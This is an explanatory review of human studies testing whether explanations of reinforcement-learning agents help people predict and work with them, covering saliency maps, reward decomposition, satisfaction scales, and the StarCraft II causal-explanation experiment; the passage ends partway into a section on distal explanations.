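# Do explanations of reinforcement-learning agents help people predict and work with them? The evidence from human studies

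## Reinforcement-learning agents and the explanations people are shown

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, training adjusts the agent's choices to increase its total reward. Researchers have used this method to build agents that play video games, move robots and control traffic lights.

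It is hard to tell what a reinforcement-learning agent has learned. Its decision rule is usually a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers used to compute a choice from a description of the situation. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call the result a black box, meaning that even specialists cannot say which features of the scene the network relies on or why it chose one action over another.

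Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the field that tries to explain agents' behavior in pictures, charts or sentences. Whether these explanations help depends on whether people who have seen them can predict what the agent will do next, and whether they get more done when working with it.

### A rescue robot in a corridor

Suppose a rescue robot works in a corridor of five cells, numbered from west to east. A fire extinguisher lies in cell 1, the robot stands in cell 2, a fire burns in cell 4 and an injured person lies in cell 5. The robot can drop down a ledge from cell 2 to cell 3 but cannot climb back up. It earns 20 points for reaching the person, loses 1 point for every move, and loses 10 if it enters the fire without the extinguisher.

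The *state* is the information the robot has at one moment: its cell, what it carries, where the fire is. An *action* is a move open to it, here one cell west or one cell east. The *policy* is the rule that assigns an action to each state, in notation π(s) = a. (Some policies assign probabilities to the actions instead, so that the same state can lead to different moves on different runs.)

To compare two moves one has to look past the next reward. The Q-value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

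Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the move itself, r₁ is the reward for the next move, and so on. E is the average over anything that depends on chance, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

With γ = 1, every reward counts in full. If the robot heads east, it needs three moves and burns itself on the way, for a total of 20 − 3 − 10 = 7. If it first goes west to collect the extinguisher, it needs five moves but the fire does no harm, for a total of 20 − 5 = 15. So the robot goes west. The immediate reward alone can't explain this choice, because the first move loses one point in either direction and the totals differ only through later rewards. With γ = 0.9, the totals fall to about 4.5 and 9.0, and the robot still goes west.

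When a rescue robot moves away from an injured person to get an extinguisher, a bystander who has not noticed the extinguisher may not understand why. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, attribute such puzzling behaviour to training, which maximises the total reward over a whole episode (one run from start to finish) and does not require each action to look sensible by itself. Qing and colleagues give the example of a navigation agent that sends the driver on a strange route without mentioning the traffic jam it is avoiding.

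An odd move may also be a mistake, and an observer may not be able to tell a mistake from foresight. Towers and colleagues noticed that the agents they had trained to play Ms. Pacman sometimes made moves that looked poor even to people who knew what each agent was meant to achieve.

### What an explanation can look like

A saliency map highlights the parts of a scene that most influenced the agent's choice. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) describe one way to make such a map, which is to blur a patch of the image and measure how far the policy's output shifts. If the extinguisher is blurred, the robot may well go east, so the map highlights the extinguisher, and probably the fire too. The viewer still has to work out why they matter. Milani and colleagues regard saliency as insufficient for explaining these agents because people draw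 highly subjective conclusions from it.

Reward decomposition splits the reward the agent expects from each action into its sources. The designer names the sources before training starts, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each, and the parts add up to the whole. For the robot's first move the display would hold these figures, usually as bars:

| Source of reward | Go west | Go east |
|---|---|---|
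| Reaching the injured person | +20 | +20 |
| Moves | −5 | −3 |
| Burns | 0 | −10 |
| Total | 15 | 7 |

The bars show the trade-off between two extra moves and ten points of damage. In a real agent, though, the bars show learned estimates, and if training has gone badly, a mistaken forecast will look as clear as a correct one.

A causal explanation traces an action through its effects to the agent's goal. For example, the robot goes west because that gives it the extinguisher, which prevents burns on the way to the injured person. A distal explanation also names the later action that this one makes possible, here putting out the fire in cell 4. Software can derive both kinds of explanation from a diagram of causes and effects. Some research groups draw that diagram by hand and others have a program learn it, according to a later review by Saulières (2025), also titled *A Survey of Explainable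 Reinforcement Learning*.

Some counterfactual explanations compare the agent's action with one it could have taken: "Going east would have saved two moves but lost ten points to burns." Others describe what the agent would have done in a different situation: "Without the fire, the robot would have gone east." It would have done so because the direct route would then be worth 17. Explanations of the second kind are uncommon in research on these agents. Saulières lists only five papers that construct altered situations to explain a choice of action.

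A policy summary is a short selection of moments, or a text, meant to convey the agent's overall behaviour. An algorithm chooses the clips so that people don't have to watch hundreds of runs. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir published in 2018, scores each state by the gap between its best and worst action, max Q − min Q, and shows the high-scoring states with a little of what came before and after. The robot's starting position has a gap of 15 − 7 = 8. In a corridor with no fire and no ledge, a wrong step wastes only two moves, so the gap is 2 and HIGHLIGHTS would probably leave the moment out. Milani and colleagues point out that this rule favours extreme moments, which in a complicated environment can be so far apart in time that the viewer cannot tell how they fit together.

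A decision tree is a chain of questions that ends in an action. The first question in the robot's tree might be whether there is a fire ahead. If there isn't, the robot goes east. If there is, the next question is whether it has the extinguisher. It goes east if it does and west if it doesn't. Some researchers train the agent so that the tree is the policy. Others fit a tree afterwards as a readable copy of a neural network, but Milani and colleagues warn that such a copy is based only on the situations it learned from, so it can be wrong in others. For example, if the robot is in cell 3 of the corridor without the extinguisher, this tree sends it west, against a ledge it cannot climb, although the right move is east through the fire.

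The simplest form is the status explanation, a message that describes what the agent is doing or is about to do, such as "Fetching the extinguisher." It doesn't have to include a reason, but a person can read it in a second.

Most of these are local explanations, which account for one decision in one situation. A policy summary is a global explanation, which describes how the agent behaves in general. A decision tree can be both, because one path through it accounts for one move and the whole tree describes the policy. In their surveys, Milani and colleagues group trees with the methods that explain single actions, while Saulières groups them with explanations of the policy, reasoning that the reader gets the policy first and derives the single action from it.

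Someone trying to predict the robot's behavior could learn why it went west this time and still not know what it will do in a burning stairwell. A summary of its past rescues might help them predict that, but a summary has to leave out detail, perhaps including the detail that determines what the robot does next.

### Who needs the explanation, and when

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) divides the uses of explanations into debugging and teaming. Debugging happens before release, when developers check that the agent behaves as they expect, and after an accident, when investigators want to know why it acted as it did. The rescue robot's developers might ask whether it goes west because the extinguisher is there, or because west happened to be the right way to start in every training corridor. Both policies produce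 the same move in this corridor, but only the one that heads for the extinguisher is safe to install in another building.

Gyevnar and Towers divide teaming into three arrangements. In oversight, a person observes or instructs the agent, like a fire officer who can call back a robot. In support, the agent helps with a person's task; their example is a program that helps people solve chess puzzles. In cooperation, the person and the agent act in the same environment and depend on each other. Gyevnar and Towers caution that an explanation made for one audience may fail another. An explanation that helps a researcher find a fault may not help a user decide how far to trust the agent.

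Experiments also differ in whether people watch an agent or share a task with it. *CausalXRL* (2026) tested observers, who looked at positions from a small strategy game and chose the agent's next plan, such as building a barracks and then more ranged units, from a list. One group had the current position and could look back at earlier ones. The other could not look back but had diagrams of local causes and effects. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), observers also answered prediction questions, but about several agents at once.

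As an example of a person sharing an environment with an agent, Gyevnar and Towers describe a grid world in which a trained agent controls a soldier and a person controls a villager who farms, while skeletons try to kill them both. The person receives a message that the soldier is about to cross a bridge because a skeleton is coming from the south. The person can then move closer to the soldier and keep farming under its protection. A correct forecast helps only if the person acts on it in time, and reading the message takes attention away from the farm. The person's response also changes what the agent faces next. Someone watching a recorded game has none of these pressures, so an explanation that raises scores in a watching study may still be useless or distracting to a teammate.

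### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Most papers in the field propose a method without testing it with users. Towers and colleagues cite the 2024 journal version of Milani's survey, which found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers. The 2022 version had found them in 12 of 49. In the newest of these counts, which covers work up to 2024, Saulières found user studies in 55 of 238 papers.

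These counts come to 22, 24 and 23 per cent, so a much larger collection of papers gives almost the same proportion. However, the counts are not independent, because Saulières started from the papers in twelve earlier surveys, including Milani's. Milani and colleagues also object that some user studies give an incomplete picture of whether an explanation works, because people can believe an explanation is useful when it is not.

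The reported figure for explainable AI as a whole is far lower. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found 237 papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms related to human testing. Of these, 54 per cent contained a human evaluation, or about 0.7 per cent of all papers on explainable AI. This is probably an underestimate, because the search would miss user studies mentioned only in the body of a paper. The figure is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement-learning researchers test their explanations thirty times as often as other explainable-AI researchers.

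The agents in these tests are mostly small policies that play games. Saulières notes that most saliency experiments used Atari 2600 games. Towers and colleagues trained their Ms. Pacman agents for 10 million steps with a standard algorithm, and they suggest repeating the study with stronger algorithms and longer training, such as 200 million steps. Newer work still uses games. *ReShap* (2026) asked people to work out an agent's action in Atari scenes from a readable version of its policy.

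The participants can also be unrepresentative of ordinary users. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compared text explanations, audio explanations and no explanation among 38 people from a local academic community. On average, they rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10, and 84 per cent played at least weekly. Gyevnar and Towers justify their proposals by pointing to "agentic systems" that run on ever-larger neural networks. Experienced gamers' success in understanding a small game-playing policy is weak evidence about how well ordinary users would understand such systems.

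## How prediction, understanding and satisfaction are measured

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps by asking people to predict what the agent will do next, describe how it decides, or rate the explanation, or by having them work with the agent and measuring how much gets done. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) uses a scheme from earlier work with three levels: satisfaction, comprehension and team performance. An explanation can score well on one level and poorly on another, so a claim that it "works" means little unless the reader knows which level the study measured.

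### Four prediction tests

Gyevnar and Towers describe four ways to test prediction. In one, next-action prediction, the participant looks at a situation and picks the agent's next move from a list. For the rescue robot in cell 2 of its corridor, the choices are west and east. The test is easy to build because researchers only have to run the policy in a set of situations and record its moves. They can also ask participants for the next several moves or the move the agent rates worst.

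A correct answer shows that the person can infer the action from the explanation, but it is little evidence that they understand the plan behind the action. Someone who answers "west" may think that the robot is fetching the extinguisher, backing away from the fire or malfunctioning. An agent may take thousands of actions to reach its goal, and Gyevnar and Towers doubt that a researcher who reviewed hundreds of single-move explanations would understand its larger reasoning.

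The explanation can also reveal the action participants are asked to predict. If they read "Going west to fetch the extinguisher", nearly all will answer correctly. Researchers therefore have to remove the action from the explanation before the test. But naming the action may be the most useful thing the explanation does, so they may end up testing a version that no user would want.

In goal prediction, participants identify what the agent is trying to achieve overall. Researchers write several reward functions, train a separate agent on each, and have participants match an agent to a goal described in plain words. For the soldier in their grid world, Gyevnar and Towers suggest goals such as protecting the villager, killing only skeletons, or dying as soon as possible. The strange goals are useful because participants can't rely on common sense when the agent might be trying to die. Training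 an agent for every goal takes a lot of resources, and the goals must not overlap. An explanation that states the goal would again make the test invalid.

In sub-goal prediction, participants say what the agent is trying to do over its next few actions. For the robot, the answer might be "fetch the extinguisher". This is close to what a developer wants to know when a long run goes wrong, and an explanation can mention the next move or the final goal without revealing the answer. However, Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers may have to choose situations by hand and label them with a sub-goal that fits the agent's later behaviour. Researchers might label the same situation differently, for example as "fetch the extinguisher" or "prepare to put out the fire".

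In the fourth test, participants identify a change to the situation that would alter the agent's action, meaning a new state s′ such that π(s′) ≠ π(s), or such that π(s′) is one particular action. They choose from a list of altered scenes or edit the scene themselves. In the corridor, removing the fire sends the robot east. Removing the extinguisher also sends it east, because a detour to the west would then be worth only 5 points, compared with 7 for the direct route. Making the ledge climbable doesn't change the robot's action. A person who can sort these three changes knows what the decision depends on, which researchers can't establish by asking only for the agent's next action.

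Researchers can check an answer to this test by running the policy on the altered scene. Checking that a participant has found the smallest change that works is much harder, because it requires searching many altered scenes. The test is poorly suited to counterfactual explanations because they usually contain the answer.

Researchers can also measure response time in any of these tests. It gives a rough idea of how much mental effort the explanation demands, but the data are noisy because a participant who answers slowly may be thinking hard or may be distracted.

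### With the explanation in view, or from memory

Some tests leave the explanation on the screen while participants answer, which measures whether they can read it. Others remove it first or use situations it did not cover, which measures whether participants have learned something about the agent that they can use elsewhere.

Gyevnar and Towers do not separate predictions made with an explanation of the situation at hand from predictions made after studying explanations of other situations. Their formal definition of next-action prediction gives the participant a situation and an explanation of the policy in that situation. In their worked example, however, participants first study the Q-values of a soldier's actions in various scenarios and then predict its move in another one. A high score on the first kind of test would be better evidence that an explanation helps a developer who can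 keep it open while debugging than that it helps a firefighter who saw it in training and now has to work beside the robot.

*ReShap* tested people while they could see the explanation, a decision tree fitted to the recorded choices of an agent trained to play Ms. Pacman. The 50 participants saw the tree and four game situations, and had to work out which action the tree led to in each. The study recorded their answers and response times, and after the fourth question it asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

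Participants answered by comparing feature values with the tree's thresholds. In an example from the paper, feature 13 of the scene is 6.81, above the first threshold of 0.81, so the reader takes the right branch. Feature 7 is 0.00 and feature 11 is 11.71, below their thresholds of 1.97 and 20.08, so the reader goes left twice and arrives at action 7. The features come from a neural network that compresses the game image into 16 numbers, and none of them has a name. A participant could follow every branch correctly without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. The authors list this lack of meaning among the limitations of their method.

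The study also marked answers against the tree's output, which can differ from the original agent's action. In another game, LunarLander, one of the *ReShap* trees chose the same action as the agent in 78 per cent of states, so someone who read that tree perfectly would have mispredicted the agent's action in 22 per cent.

The study's result is hard to interpret for other reasons too. The paper describes no comparison group that answered without the tree, and it charts the answers without stating an overall accuracy. The printed questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree begins with feature 13, so readers can't work out the correct answers from the paper unless the missing values are all zero.

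### Guesses and repeated answers

Even a clean prediction test needs two adjustments before its score means much. Suppose that participants get 60 per cent of the answers right on questions with four options. Blind guessing would earn 25 per cent. If people either know an answer or guess at random, then the observed share p consists of the share they know, k, plus a quarter of the rest:

p = k + (1 − k)/4

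so k = (0.60 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.47. On this assumption people knew 47 per cent of the answers, and luck supplied the other 13 points.

Blind guessing is often too low a floor, because agents repeat themselves. If the agent makes the same move in half of the test situations, a participant who always names that move scores 50 per cent. Measured from there, a score of 60 per cent shrinks to (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 20 per cent. *ReShap* contains an extreme case. One of its Ms. Pacman agents chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded moves, so anyone who noticed the habit could have predicted that agent perfectly with no idea of why it behaved that way. (The 50 participants saw the tree of a different agent.)

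Researchers can't calculate how much people can work out from the picture and common sense, so Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group with no explanation. They also suggest that some studies give this group a plain description of the agent's next action, which would test whether people need the agent's reasons or only need to know what it will do.

The other adjustment concerns sample size. If thirty people answer four questions each, the researcher has 120 answers, but these are not 120 independent observations. A person who has misunderstood the explanation will probably get several questions wrong, and an experienced gamer will probably get several right. Statisticians describe this with the within-person correlation ρ, which is 0 if a person's answers are unrelated to each other and 1 if they are always all right or all wrong. With m answers per person, the effective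 number of observations is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For ρ = 0.2 this gives 120 / (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 75. If 60 per cent of the answers are correct, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 11 percentage points. A researcher who treated all 120 answers as independent would report a margin of about 9 points, and might mistake a chance difference between two groups for a real one. The same problem arises in the published tests of causal explanations in the strategy game StarCraft II.

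If the correlation in *ReShap* is also 0.2, the same calculation reduces its 200 answers to the equivalent of 125 independent ones. Adding participants would not have made up for the small number of questions, because everyone would still have been tested on the same four situations, which are a tiny sample of what happens in Ms. Pacman.

### Descriptions of how the agent decides

A prediction score doesn't show what the person was thinking. To study the mental model behind it, researchers can ask people to think aloud, draw a diagram of how the system works, explain it in their own words or find the errors in a faulty explanation. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a review of evaluation methods, lists eleven such techniques. One is prediction, which the review calls a quick method that works best if participants also rate their confidence and write down their reasons.

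Scoring a description takes more work than scoring a prediction. One method in the review is to break an expert's account into separate statements and count how many appear in the participant's account. For the rescue robot, an expert might list four: fire reduces the score, the extinguisher prevents burns, the robot cannot climb back up the ledge, and every move reduces the score by one point. A participant who gives only the first two gets 50 per cent. This measures only completeness, so researchers have to count false statements separately.

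People who do well on one measure of understanding may do badly on another. The review cites a study in which participants who drew more adequate diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour better. In older work on simulated industrial plants, operators could control a process well with a limited or incorrect understanding of it. The review therefore recommends using more than one technique. Because interviews and transcripts take a long time to analyse, it suggests limiting this analysis to 10 to 12 participants. If their mental models match their performance, later studies can measure performance alone.

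### The explanation satisfaction scale

Many studies also ask people what they think of the explanation, often with questions from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. To measure it, people rate eight statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement) after working with the system. Four statements cover whether the person understands how the system works and whether the explanation seems satisfying, detailed enough and complete. The other four cover whether the explanation tells them how to use the system, serves their goals, shows how accurate the system is and lets them judge when to trust it.

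Hoffman and colleagues drew these themes from psychological research on explanation and on trust in machines. They wrote nine candidate statements. At a meeting that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored for explainable-AI researchers, they asked 35 people whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary. Many found the statement about irrelevant details confusing, and the final scale omits it. On an index from −1 to 1, average agreement ranged from 0.43 among people with doctorates to 0.60 among computer scientists. Hoffman and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of 0.50 but treat the whole range as reasonably high agreement.

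The paper also reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, which is a good value. Alpha measures how closely the answers to a questionnaire's items move together. However, the figure appears in the account of the expert survey, before any user had rated an explanation, so it may describe how experts judged the statements and not how users respond to them. It also fits poorly with the reported average correlation of 0.71 between items, since eight items with that correlation would normally have an alpha of about 0.95.

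Hoffman and colleagues then tested whether good explanations scored higher on the scale than bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasting and phone navigation. The bad versions were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but, with so few raters, not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p < 0.08). The eight published statements allow at most 40 points, so the raters must have used a longer version or a different scoring rule. Hoffman and colleagues conclude from this test that the scale is valid. At best, it shows that people can recognise a poor explanation of a familiar device, which is easier than choosing between two competent explanations of an unfamiliar agent.

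*Measures for explainable AI*, the journal version of this work, prints only seven statements. It omits the one about when to trust the system and gives no reliability figure for the shorter scale. Other questionnaires have been checked more thoroughly. *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test* (2023) describes a pilot study, a revised questionnaire, an analysis of how its items group together, a test of alpha and a comparison of people's answers with quantitative metrics. Those results support only that questionnaire, not Hoffman's.

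Even a high alpha would not show what the items have in common. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated explanations in 30 scenarios on qualities such as completeness, consistency and trust, and most of these ratings rose with overall satisfaction. Participants may have formed one general impression and expressed it several times. The most satisfying explanations, however, were neither too simple nor too complex. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment in which more complex explanations received lower satisfaction ratings. A short explanation might therefore score higher than a long one on this scale because it is easier to read, even if it tells people less about the agent.

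### Checklists, trust and workload

Hoffman and colleagues also wrote a checklist of explanation quality for researchers who did not build the system. Its seven yes-or-no questions cover much the same topics as the satisfaction scale, but these researchers judge the explanation by itself, before anyone tries to use it. An explanation of the rescue robot could pass because it is clear, detailed and accurate, and still leave a bystander dissatisfied because it omits whether to get out of the way.

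Studies sometimes mix the two instruments. In *ADESSE*, Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked players of a taxi game to rate explanations on seven statements. The paper describes the statements as adapted from Hoffman's satisfaction scale, but their wording is closer to the checklist's. For instance, players rated whether the explanations were "actionable", a word that appears in the checklist but not in the scale. The answers may still be informative, but Hoffman's figures for the scale don't apply to them.

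Trust scales measure how people view the agent itself. In *Measures for explainable AI*, people rate their agreement with eight statements, including that they are confident in the tool, find its outputs predictable, feel wary of it and can count on it to be correct all the time. Agreeing with the last of these is reasonable only if the tool never makes mistakes. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that explanations should increase trust only where the system deserves it. A good explanation of a badly trained robot should lower people's trust in the robot, though it may raise their satisfaction with the explanation. A study that finds higher trust has not shown an improvement unless it also reports how reliable the agent was.

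Researchers use workload scales to check whether an explanation makes a task more demanding. The best known is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, on which people rate the task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and success. The overall score is the average of the six ratings, sometimes weighted by how much each mattered in the task. If people reported a heavier workload with an explanation than without one, that would suggest that reading it distracts them from the task.

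### Scoring a shared task

When people work with an agent, the obvious measure is the team's performance, in points earned or tasks completed. Gyevnar and Towers note that this is usually easy to record, but that teams can do well without an explanation. A strong agent may make up for a confused partner, or a skilled player for a weak agent.

They also propose counting conflicts, such as the partners blocking each other, attempting the same job or failing to communicate accurately. In their grid world, the villager and the soldier might stay side by side for safety, so that no farming gets done. Counting conflicts can reveal a coordination problem that the final score doesn't show, but researchers have to define them separately for each environment. Completion time is simpler to record. Between two teams that do equally well, the faster one is usually better, though speed alone doesn't show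 that the explanation was effective.

Fluency ratings measure how smoothly the person felt the partners worked together. Like satisfaction ratings, they are opinions and can differ from the score, because a person may enjoy working with an agent that stays out of the way and contributes little.

*ADESSE* combined several of these measures. Participants played a taxi driver on a 20-by-20 grid, earning 10 points for each passenger they dropped off and losing 1 for each step they drove without a passenger. An adviser recommended each move. One part predicted where passengers would request rides, and another, trained by reinforcement learning, used that prediction to choose a move. Players could follow or ignore the advice.

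The study compared two explanations of the advice. The new one was a map coloured by supply and demand, with arrows showing the adviser's preferred move in every cell and a short list of the factors behind its forecast. The other was a set of five saliency maps at each step. All 28 participants used each explanation for twelve steps, and half started with the saliency maps. This within-subjects design compares each person with themselves, which reduces the effect of differences between fast and slow players.

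Participants rated the new explanation higher on all seven satisfaction statements. They also chose faster with it, taking 38.78 on average against 52.82 with the saliency maps (p = 0.007; the paper gives no unit, but these are presumably seconds). Their average reward was 98.18 with the new explanation and 90.18 with the saliency maps, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.0796). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain, calculated from the published figures, is about −1 to 17 points, so the new explanation may have helped a good deal or not at all. The abstract still lists a higher reward as a finding, and the body of the paper calls the hypothesis partially supported.

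Schleibaum and colleagues compared one average time and one total reward per person in each condition, so they did not treat hundreds of choices as independent. A bigger weakness is that nobody played with the advice but no explanation. Participants may have been faster with the new explanation because one map takes less time to read than five, as Schleibaum and colleagues suggest, and they might have been faster still with no explanation. The study also recorded how often people followed the advice, but its results section gives no figure. Without it, one can't tell whether the explanation affected people's willingness to take good advice, as it was meant to.

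### The case for objective measures

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should judge explanations mainly by "actionability", which is an explanation's ability to change human behaviour. They say ratings may depend heavily on who is answering and how each question is phrased. Researchers often borrow Hoffman's questions without knowing enough about survey design, then declare an explanation successful without testing it for its intended purpose and audience. *Measures for explainable AI* itself acknowledges that people can feel satisfied while their understanding is fragmentary or wrong. The Ms. Pacman experiment by Towers and colleagues supports this, since participants' ratings did not track their accuracy.

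Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, call a test "objective" only if it involves no people, and they classify even prediction tests as subjective. Their software measures fidelity, for example by hiding the features that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the agent's choice changes. It also measures stability, or whether the explanation stays much the same after a tiny change to the input. Xiong and colleagues warn that relying too much on human judges can reward explanations for being persuasive, and that results vary with the judges' skill.

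A convincing but false explanation can distort ratings much more than prediction tests, because it should lead people to predict the wrong action and so lower their score. Results also depend on participants' skill, but users differ in skill too, and it is useful to know if only experts can follow an explanation. Computed tests can check whether an explanation is faithful to the agent, but not whether people can understand it. For example, a set of saliency maps could be perfectly faithful and still be too much for a non-expert to read. Computed tests are best used to reject false explanations before people see them.

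Prediction tests measure teamwork only indirectly. Shymanski cites an argument that neither people's opinions nor tests of their mental models are good predictors of how well explanations work in human-AI teams, and that researchers interested in teams should measure team performance directly.

Gyevnar and Towers still want researchers to collect ratings. People may refuse to use an explanation they dislike, even if it helps them, and researchers couldn't detect this from prediction scores alone. Confidence ratings are especially useful alongside accuracy. Suppose two people each predict six of the robot's ten moves correctly. One is confident about those six and unsure about the rest, so she knows when to keep her distance. The other is confident about all ten, so he won't know to keep his distance during the four he gets wrong. Gyevnar and Towers warn that strong false beliefs like his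 can leave people worse off than having no explanation.

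## Causal explanations in StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build a base, raise an army and try to destroy the opponent's base. The order of construction matters. For example, a player must build a barracks before training marines, the basic soldiers. An agent may therefore spend a long time on buildings that don't harm the enemy, and a newcomer may not see why it needs them. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) developed causal explanations for such an agent and tested them on 120 people. In a follow-up study, they added to the explanations the later action that each step makes possible.

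### Reading an answer off a graph

The explanations come from an action influence model, a graph of causes and effects that researchers draw by hand. Madumal and colleagues simplified the game to four actions: build a supply depot, build a barracks, train a marine and attack. Nine variables describe the state, including the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks, allied units, and enemy units and buildings destroyed. Each arrow runs from a cause to an effect and is labelled with the action the agent must take for the cause to have that effect. For instance, supply depots and barracks affect the number of allied units only when the agent trains marines. The chains of arrows end at the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed, which represent the agent's reward.

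The graph gives only the direction of each effect. To estimate its size, software fits an equation to the agent's recorded experience during training. In the example above, the equation has the form

allied units = F(supply depots, barracks), if the action is "train a marine"

and the software updates it only with moments in which the agent trained a marine.

Suppose a user asks why the agent built a supply depot. The software starts with the variable that the action changes directly, the number of depots, and follows the arrows to the rewards. Its answer is the resulting chain, from depots to allied units to destroyed units and buildings. If the chain were longer, the software would keep only the first and last links, which give the user the immediate reason and the goal.

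To answer a "why not" question, the software compares the action the agent took with the one the user asked about. In the paper's example, the agent has 12 workers, one supply depot, two barracks and 22 allied units. It builds another depot, and the user asks why it didn't build a barracks. The software traces the chain for each action, then uses the equations to simulate the best conditions for choosing the barracks. The simulated state has three depots instead of one, and the other listed values are the same. The software puts this difference into a sentence template. In short, the answer is that a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

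The user learns little from this answer. The template leaves out both numbers, so the user can't see that one depot is too few. The goal doesn't explain the choice either, because in the graph, barracks also lead to more allied units and more destruction.

A more basic problem is that a "why" answer depends on the graph and the action, not on the policy. The graph shows what a supply depot is useful for in the game. If a badly trained agent built depots whether or not it needed them, the software would still explain them as a step towards destroying the enemy.

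Madumal and colleagues checked whether their equations fitted the agent's behaviour. They predicted that its next action would be the one whose equation gave the largest change, and in StarCraft II this was correct 94.7 per cent of the time. But the rule assumes that the agent is trying to follow the best policy, and it was less accurate in five other test environments, where the same kind of equation predicted between 56.9 and 83.8 per cent of actions.

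### The 120-person experiment

Madumal and colleagues recruited participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and placed each person in one of four groups of 30. The first group watched clips of the agent with a text description of each scene but no explanation. The second received "relevant variable" explanations, an older method that produces sentences such as "Action A is likely to increase variable P". The third received causal explanations. The fourth received causal explanations from a more detailed graph, which also included the small actions that make up each main action.

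Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions. They then watched five 15-second clips from a recorded game. After each clip, those in the explanation groups could ask "why" and "why not" questions and read the answers next to the relevant part of the graph. They also filled in Hoffman's satisfaction scale. The prediction test measured whether participants could apply what they had learned to new situations. They watched eight new 10-second clips and chose what the agent would do next. Four of these clips could be explained by a causal chain from the earlier clips, with different numbers, and the other four required participants to combine chains from different clips.

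Participants scored two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong prediction, for a maximum of 16. Madumal and colleagues also published scores with no points for "I don't know", which readers can use to calculate the share of correct answers.

| Group | Mean score out of 16 | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 68% |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 63% |
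| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 56% |
| No explanation | 8.53 | 53% |

The causal group beat the group without explanations by 2.4 points (p = 0.006) and the relevant-variable group by 2.0 points (p = 0.034). (These p-values follow the paper's table of comparisons. Its text swaps them.) Each question was worth two points, so the gain over no explanation was a little over one extra correct answer out of eight. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that gain runs from 0.5 to 4.3 points, or about a quarter of a question to two questions. This analysis used one total score per person, so it did not treat repeated answers from the same person as independent.

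It is harder to tell how much participants understood, because the paper's description of the answer options could mean either two or three possible actions plus "I don't know". If there were two actions, guessing would score 50 per cent, and the group without explanations did hardly better. If there were three, guessing would score 33 per cent, and this group must have worked out a good deal from the clips alone. The two sets of scores imply that participants answered "I don't know" only about six times out of 960.

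The group given the detailed graph scored 1.7 points more than the group without explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.097). This group did not do significantly worse than the group given the simpler graph, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra detail did any harm.

Participants may have learned more about StarCraft II than about this particular agent. They rated their experience of the game at 2.02 out of 5 on average, and the graph shows several of the game's rules, such as the need for barracks before marines. The study had no group that read a short guide to the rules, and such a group might have scored as well as the causal group. Within the causal group, Madumal and colleagues found no correlation between how many questions people asked and how they scored (p = 0.33). If the answers taught people how the agent behaved, those who asked more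 should probably have scored higher, although a sample of 30 could easily miss a modest effect.

On a five-point scale, participants rated causal explanations significantly higher than the older relevant-variable explanations for completeness (by 0.87 points), sufficient detail (1.01) and overall satisfaction (0.74). Compared with no explanation, where participants saw only a plain description of the scene, causal explanations rated significantly higher only for sufficient detail (0.75 points, p = 0.039). On whether the explanation helped them understand, the causal group did not clearly differ from either of the others. The published differences also imply that people rated the plain description slightly higher than the relevant-variable explanations on all four questions, so part of the causal explanations' advantage over the older method may reflect how little people liked that method.

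Madumal and colleagues expected that people who understood the agent better would also trust it more. They asked participants whether the agent seemed predictable, reliable and safe, and whether they felt confident in it. None of the differences between groups was significant. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent before they trust it, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy player. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists trust among the measures on which causal explanations did better.

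### How people explain the agent themselves

The causal answers give an action's effects and the goal, but not the actions in between. In *Distal Explanations for Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue that people often explain events through opportunity chains, in which A enables B and B causes C. In their example, a storm leaves water on a road, the water freezes, and the next day someone slips on the ice. The storm made the fall possible but did not cause it by itself.

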